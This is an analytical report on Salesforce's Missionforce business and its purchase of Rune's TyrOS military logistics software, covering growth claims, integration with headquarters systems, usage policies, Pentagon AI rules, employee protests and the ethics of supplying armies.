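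OpenAI's models will also work in the Missionforce Policy Engine. A model turns an approved policy document into program code and writes test cases, and a person must approve the output before anyone uses it. The code always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a language model may not. Salesforce's example is a state health insurance programme that rechecks a child's eligibility when the family's income changes. Missionforce now covers civilian work as well as defence.

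Missionforce Operations, another product in the September announcement, is closer to Rune's work. In Salesforce's example, AI agents search several depots for a spare part, then draw up the transfer papers and a dispatch schedule. Salesforce says this can help reduce equipment downtime "from days to minutes", but that can only be true of the paperwork, since the part still has to be delivered.

By the start of December, Salesforce had added Missionforce Foundry, a platform where agencies can train and run their own models, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Launches Missionforce Foundry for Secure Government AI* (2026). In a test with an unnamed federal science agency, two hours of training on satellite images raised an Nvidia model's accuracy at detecting wildfires from 26 percent to 88.4 percent. On a yes-or-no question, 26 percent is worse than guessing, so either the task was more complex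 than that or the untrained model often gave unusable answers. The improvement is a good reason to train models on an agency's own data, though satellite images have little in common with supply records.

### Growth of 80 percent

Salesforce says its defence business is growing by 80 percent a year. EconoTimes traces the figure to a company update of 16 September, and Salesforce repeated it when it announced the Rune deal. Salesforce has not said how large the business was before, or whether the figure measures revenue or the value of new contracts. When Missionforce launched, OODA Loop noted that Salesforce did not disclose its revenue from government contracts. Salesforce came closest to giving a starting figure in the launch release, carried in Intelligence Community News' *Salesforce unveils Missionforce*, where it referred to a "multi-billion-dollar" global public sector business, of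 which defence is only a part.

How much the defence business's growth is worth depends heavily on the starting figure. Xinhua reports that Salesforce expects its total revenue to rise by 11 to 12 percent this year, or about $4.8 billion. The table shows how much of that increase the defence business would supply from three hypothetical starting figures.

| Defence revenue a year earlier | Defence revenue now | Increase | Share of Salesforce's total increase |
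|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $90 million | $40 million | 0.8 percent |
| $200 million | $360 million | $160 million | 3 percent |
| $1 billion | $1.8 billion | $800 million | 17 percent |

The last row is unlikely because revenue of $1.8 billion would be more than three times what the Army contract allows in an average year, although the whole Pentagon can order through it. If Salesforce is counting new contracts, one deal could explain the growth. A business that signed $90 million of contracts in one year would grow by 80 percent if it signed another $90 million the next year plus the $72 million Air Force agreement.

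Salesforce also says it has customers in all six branches of the US military, according to Reuters. A customer could be one small office, however, and the Air Force agreement alone covers two of the six branches. In January, Salesforce promised to explain the Army contract's effect on its finances when it next reported results. The later reports of 80 percent growth give no dollar amount.

### One request through both systems

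Dina reports that Salesforce describes Missionforce as the system of record at headquarters and Rune as the frontline layer. Units would plan with TyrOS, and their decisions would pass to Missionforce and back without the customer having to pay for custom software to connect the two. According to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Deal Would Add Rune’s Logistics Software for Military Units* (2026), Salesforce says Rune's platform already combines records from headquarters systems with updates from units.

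Tuttle, Rune's chief executive, said the sale would help the company connect logistics "from the frontline to the enterprise", where "enterprise" means the large organisation behind the fighting units. Collins said Salesforce was "doubling down on national security". Salesforce calls Rune's tools "super intelligence", following the US administration's 2026 name for all AI. The term does not imply that the tools are more intelligent than people.

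Outside assessments are scarce. Metinko wrote only that Salesforce appeared to be "heavily eyeing government and defense". Alan Webber, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, said the Army contract marked a shift "from buying software to orchestrating outcomes at scale". Salesforce published that comment in its own release nine months before the Rune deal, so Webber was not assessing whether the two products would work well together.

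Missionforce already handles the Air Force's vehicles. In a hypothetical Air Force request, a team at a remote Pacific airstrip has three fuel trucks, and one breaks down while the network is unavailable.

1. A mechanic records the fault in TyrOS on a laptop. TyrOS compares the two working trucks with the planned flights and forecasts a shortage in three days. It suggests borrowing a truck from another airstrip or asking headquarters for one, and an officer decides to ask headquarters.
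2. The laptop stores the request until it finds a connection, then sends a short message giving the type of truck, the place and the date.
3. Missionforce records the request and lists suitable trucks. A fleet manager chooses one on Guam and reserves it so that no other base can take it.
4. The decision goes back to TyrOS, which adds the truck to its forecast and proposes a ship or aircraft to carry it.
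5. When the truck arrives, the team logs it in TyrOS. Missionforce updates the truck's location after the next connection.

The time this takes depends heavily on the connection. If it opens for ten minutes every 12 hours, the request waits six hours on average before it leaves the laptop. If the fleet manager decides within those ten minutes, the team gets the answer straight away. Otherwise the answer waits for the next connection, which raises the average to 18 hours. Cutting the search from days to minutes helps a great deal, but avoiding the extra 12 hours depends on someone at headquarters being ready to decide.

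The mechanic may also repair the truck while the team is out of contact, and headquarters may still send a replacement that nobody needs. An expiry time on each request would prevent some of this waste, but a short limit could cancel requests from units that are only keeping radio silence. The two systems also need a rule about who may change which record. For example, the team at the airstrip could have the final say on whether its own trucks work, and headquarters on where the spare ones go.

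In the Army, the same request might never reach Missionforce, because Salesforce's best-known customers there deal with personnel. The Army would have to move its supply and maintenance records out of GCSS-Army to make Missionforce the system of record for a fuel truck. Otherwise Missionforce would hold a copy of those records, which could also contain errors or old figures.

### What could go wrong

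Users of Salesforce's main software need a working link to its servers, even in the air-gapped version. Salesforce has some experience with offline software. One product it announced in September lets field teams keep using mobile devices without a connection, but storing a repair order until later is much simpler than forecasting fuel use or deciding which unit gets a truck.

Software updates are another difficulty. Salesforce can update its cloud software for many customers at once, but a laptop that has been offline for three weeks will still have the old version of TyrOS. If the new Missionforce requires information that the old TyrOS does not send, the laptop's first request after reconnecting could fail. Engineers can make Missionforce accept old messages for a year or more, but they then have to test every change against several versions of TyrOS.

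Salesforce's *A closer look at Missionforce National Security* says the product starts "from the edge to the enterprise". It reports a 35 percent improvement in "resiliency" when AI agents dealt with simulated supply disruptions, but does not define the measure. It also reports an 80 percent cut in the time analysts take to prepare briefings, with 99 percent accuracy, and credits this information to Salesforce's commercial division. None of these figures measures how the software performs when a military unit loses its connection.

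Having one owner should make Missionforce and TyrOS easier to connect to each other, but it does not connect them to anything else. Suppose a military service has four headquarters databases and three field programs. Linking each database to each program separately takes 12 connections, and owning both products lets Salesforce build one of those itself. With a common data format, each of the seven systems needs only one connection. The Army research agreement on data standards that Rune Technologies announced in 2025 could do more for integration than the sale, if other companies adopt the standards.

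Security approval could slow the plan further. The IL5 approval covers Agentforce 360 in Salesforce's cloud but not TyrOS on a laptop, and connecting the two creates a new route that data or an attacker could take between them. Each military network has an official who decides which software may run on it. That official can save time by accepting another official's tests, but can also ask for more.

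Classified plans create a harder problem because a unit planning on a secret network cannot simply send its request to an IL5 system. The number of fuel trucks at a base may be unclassified, while the date aircraft will need them is secret. The request has to pass through a guard, a device that checks it for secret information, or a person has to retype the permitted parts. Military organisations commonly set up such a guard for particular types of message, so "without custom integration" may be true only when both systems are on the same network. Salesforce lists IL4, IL5 and air-gapped environments for Missionforce, but does not specifically name IL6, the level for secret data.

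Salesforce also needs to keep the engineers who built TyrOS. They understand both the code and how supply staff work, and a replacement may need months to get a security clearance. Early departures would also disrupt Rune's trial with the 1st Cavalry Division. Salesforce could offer shares to those who stay, though these are a weaker incentive after a fall in the share price like the one in December.

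Rune's work with Anduril and Lockheed Martin may become more awkward. Rune joined their NGC2 teams as a small supplier with one product, but its new owner wants to be a prime contractor, as they are. Salesforce also sells Foundry, whose common data layer for information on personnel, assets and operations competes with the one Anduril is building for NGC2. Anduril might reasonably hesitate to show Rune's engineers its future designs unless Salesforce keeps that information from its other teams.

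Salesforce will have to decide how closely to tie TyrOS to Missionforce. If TyrOS works best with Missionforce, the other contractors will have less reason to choose it. If it works equally well with every headquarters system, Rune can keep its partners, but Salesforce gains less from owning the company. Rune's own Army contracts give it some protection if a partner loses interest, but it still depends on Anduril because TyrOS needs the NGC2 data layer to get figures from the Army's other systems.

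## Rules on military use and objections from Salesforce staff

Salesforce's published use policies do not bar military customers, but they restrict what any customer may do with the software. Some of these restrictions are hard to reconcile with a program that plans ammunition deliveries. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons concerns the choice of targets and hardly applies to supply planning.

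### What Salesforce's policies forbid

Salesforce has a general acceptable use policy and a separate one for AI. Both apply to services from the company "or its affiliates", which would include subsidiaries. One subsidiary, Computable Insights, holds Salesforce's $5.6 billion Army contract. Rune will also become a subsidiary when the sale closes. As worded, both policies would then cover its TyrOS software, unless the Army's contract provides otherwise.

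The weapons clause in Salesforce's AI policy, dated 5 August (Salesforce, 2025), applies only to generative AI, which produces text or other new content. Customers may not use generative AI for "developing, advertising, marketing, distributing, or selling" weapons, weapon accessories or explosives on the United States Munitions List, the government's list of export-controlled military goods.

The word "distributing" is a problem because, in its ordinary sense, it includes moving shells from a depot to the guns. TyrOS's forecasting is probably not generative, since it estimates quantities, but its AI agent, Saga, probably is. Read literally, the clause would let an officer use TyrOS to work out how many shells a battery needs, but not ask Saga to write the delivery plan. Salesforce is unlikely to have meant that. The clause is headed "Weapons Development", a label Salesforce also uses in its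 policy summary for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The words around "distributing" describe the arms trade, so the clause is probably aimed at manufacturers and dealers.

The rule on automated decisions covers every kind of AI. If a decision has "legal or similarly significant effects", a person must make it and must consider more than the software's recommendation. The customer must also offer the people affected an explanation. This language resembles European data protection law, which is mainly about decisions such as loans and job applications. Leaving a battalion without fuel under attack would be a significant effect, but a brigade could hardly send an explanation to every soldier affected. An officer who approves a TyrOS plan meets the main condition only if they think the plan through, and staff may stop doing that once the software is usually right.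 If TyrOS sent out an uncrewed truck without anyone's approval, no person would have made the final decision.

The general policy is harder to reconcile with TyrOS. In the version of 8 July 2025, Salesforce (2025) bars any activity in which "the use or failure of a service" may cause death, serious injury or significant damage to property. A failure of TyrOS may leave a battalion without fuel in a battle, and its normal use may deliver the shells that kill enemy soldiers. The clause has no military exception, though Salesforce may never have considered armies, since software companies often write such clauses to protect themselves from lawsuits over hospitals or power stations. Salesforce could add an exception by posting a new version of the policy, or could agree separate terms with the Army. It does not appear to have said which it will do.

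Salesforce turns away some lawful business. Fox Business' *Salesforce says some firearms can no longer be sold using company software* reports that in 2019 the company barred customers from using its software to sell certain semi-automatic weapons to private citizens. Its general policy also bars companies from using the software to run private, for-profit prisons or detention centres in the United States. Neither rule restricts the government, which can buy the same weapons and detain people itself.

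An ethics office drafts these policies with advice from a council of outside experts, executives and more junior employees, according to Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025). The office lists excessive trust in AI among the risks and recommends "mindful friction", deliberate pauses that make users think. Such pauses would reduce the speed that Rune advertises for Saga. Salesforce says in *Trust in the Era of Agents* that it reviewed more than 240 AI features for customers before releasing them in its last financial year. A review of Saga could lead Salesforce to add a pause before an officer approves an ammunition delivery, but the company has not announced one.

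### What the Pentagon's rules cover

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. That version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive does not cover TyrOS, because the software neither selects targets nor fires at them. It also does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as an uncrewed supply truck that takes its tasks from TyrOS.

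The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover non-combat as well as combat uses. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For TyrOS, "traceable" would mean that supply staff understand how it reaches a recommendation, and "governable" that they can switch it off if it works in unintended ways. However, the principles do not set a standard that a fuel forecast must meet.

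A more recent instruction could weaken Salesforce's own rules. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days, to stop suppliers from imposing limits beyond those in law. Soon afterwards the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Army signed Rune's contract about three weeks before the 180 days ran out and raised its ceiling about three months after. If the contract includes the wording, which is not publicly known, Salesforce may have little power to enforce its use policies against the Army.

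### When a delivery plan affects the fighting

Ammunition is the hardest case. Suppose two artillery batteries each request 400 shells, but the trucks can deliver only 500 in total. Somebody has to specify in the program which battery matters more. If a planner values a shell 10 percent more at the first battery, the program sends 400 there and 100 to the second. Giving the second battery the 10 percent advantage instead reverses the allocation, so a small change in one setting moves 300 shells from one battery to the other.

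The second battery may then have to cancel an attack. The directive does not apply, because nobody has asked the software to choose a target and an officer still orders the guns to fire. But the plan has helped determine which targets the guns can hit. The officer who approves the plan may not know about the 10 percent setting, or that somebody chose it weeks earlier for a different operation. To exercise real judgement, the officer would need to see the setting and the plan that the opposite setting produces.

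The directive could become relevant if software for directing artillery used TyrOS's stock figures, which NGC2's common data layer could make possible. For example, a program might recommend a distant rocket launcher because TyrOS wrongly showed that the nearest howitzers had run out of shells. If a weapon used those figures to select and attack targets by itself, the directive would apply to the weapon, and its testers would have good reason to check TyrOS's data too. There is no public evidence that any weapon uses TyrOS's figures to choose targets.

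### Letters from Salesforce staff

Salesforce employees have organised against the company's government work at least three times since 2018. Each reported dispute was about immigration enforcement, not the armed forces.

In June 2018, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider Salesforce's contract with US Customs and Border Protection, whose officers were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reports that the agency had become a customer that March and that the contract provided tools for recruiting and communications. The signatories called the agency's actions "inhumane". They also opposed the government's replacement policy of detaining children with their families, according to an earlier Fortune report (2018).

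Benioff replied in a memo that separating families was "immoral" but refused to reconsider the contract, saying that Salesforce's software was not involved in the policy. He also praised employees in the memo for organising in support of the families. Salesforce pledged $1 million to help the families, and its chief equality officer met some of the staff. Google had recently decided, after a similar protest, not to renew a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage.

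In October 2025, petitions urged Salesforce to cut its ties with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports migrants inside the country. HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026) reports that the petitions also called on the company to stop the National Guard from deploying troops to San Francisco, where Salesforce is based. Benioff had publicly supported sending the troops and later apologised, but his apology did not address the work for ICE. Some signatories of an open letter that month did not work for Salesforce, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*.

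In February 2026, more than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding that Salesforce stop doing business with ICE. HR Brew, citing CNBC, says they were responding to reports that Salesforce had offered the agency AI to help it hire 10,000 agents quickly and check tip-line reports. The letter came after Benioff joked at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building watching international employees. 404 Media obtained internal messages in which staff discussed the joke (*Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*). The Daily Beast reports that a vice-president, Craig Broscow, called on Benioff to address their concerns.

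In response to anger over Marc Benioff's jokes about ICE, the company's president, Robin Washington, told a staff meeting that "you've all been heard" and that management was "appropriately adjusting", according to Briefly's *Salesforce president says company is 'appropriately adjusting' after Marc Benioff's ICE jokes*. Salesforce does not appear to have publicly promised to give up work for ICE, and outside campaigners were still asking it to do so in September. Madrid-Lilly (2026), in *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action*, describes an open letter from students of Thích Nhất Hạnh, a Zen master who influenced Benioff. Two weeks later, union organisers and activists protested at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, according to Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026).

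The 2026 letter had more than twice as many signatures as the 2018 letter, but about 2 percent of Salesforce's staff signed each time, assuming a workforce of 30,000 in 2018 and roughly 76,000 in 2026. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reports similar concerns among staff at Google and Palantir, and says that the French company Capgemini decided to sell a US subsidiary that had an ICE contract.

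No Salesforce employees appear to have publicly objected to the Rune purchase by early December 2026, and Dina and Reuters do not mention any objections. This silence is weak evidence that staff approve, since the deal is small and had been announced only five weeks earlier. Some employees may see supplying soldiers as different from helping to deport people, and others may be afraid to speak up after layoffs. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, published in July, asked whether an "increasingly precarious" technology workforce could resist military work.

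### Saving soldiers and sustaining a war

Collins, the chief executive of Missionforce, makes a general case for Salesforce's military work in TechCrunch's *Salesforce launches 'Missonforce,' a national security-focused business unit*, saying the goal is to help "warfighters" and the organisations supporting them work "smarter, faster, and more efficiently". A more specific argument for logistics software is that supply convoys are dangerous. A 2009 study by the Army Environmental Policy Institute found that about one person was killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007. At that rate, software that made 240 convoys unnecessary would prevent about ten casualties. Barron's example of four tankers carrying fuel that nobody had room for suggests how better information could prevent such trips, although no published trial of TyrOS has counted convoys avoided.

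Supporters can also point out that people still make the decisions and, as Olsen argues, that those decisions do not concern lethal force. Olsen's argument is reasonable for fuel, food and spare parts, but less convincing for ammunition, as the example of the two batteries shows.

Critics can answer that an army cannot fight without supplies, so whoever improves its supplies shares some responsibility for the fighting. Nobody appears to have published this argument about Rune, but Salesforce employees made a similar one about immigration. They objected to recruiting software for immigration agencies because of what the agencies' officers did, even though the software was not used to detain people. Benioff answered in 2018 that the product was separate from the policy. That would be harder to argue for TyrOS, because one of its purposes is to get ammunition to the units that will fire it.

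Philosophers of war have argued about where to draw this line. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer distinguished people who make what soldiers need to fight, such as weapons, from those who make what they need to live, such as food. Cécile Fabre challenged the distinction in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009), since hungry soldiers cannot fight for long either. Both were discussing whom an enemy may attack, not whether a company should accept a contract. If Walzer's distinction were applied to contracts, TyrOS would fall on both sides of it, because it plans deliveries of both meals and shells.

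Salesforce's AI policy makes customers responsible for deciding whether their use of the technology is safe. This does not resolve the moral objection, though it may settle who pays if something goes wrong. Both sides can agree that better logistics protects an army's soldiers and lets it fight harder and for longer. They disagree largely about whether to trust the government to fight only justified wars. An employee might gladly help supply troops defending an ally but refuse to help with an invasion. Salesforce cannot easily make that choice for each war, because the Army can order TyrOS until June 2031 without saying where it will use it.
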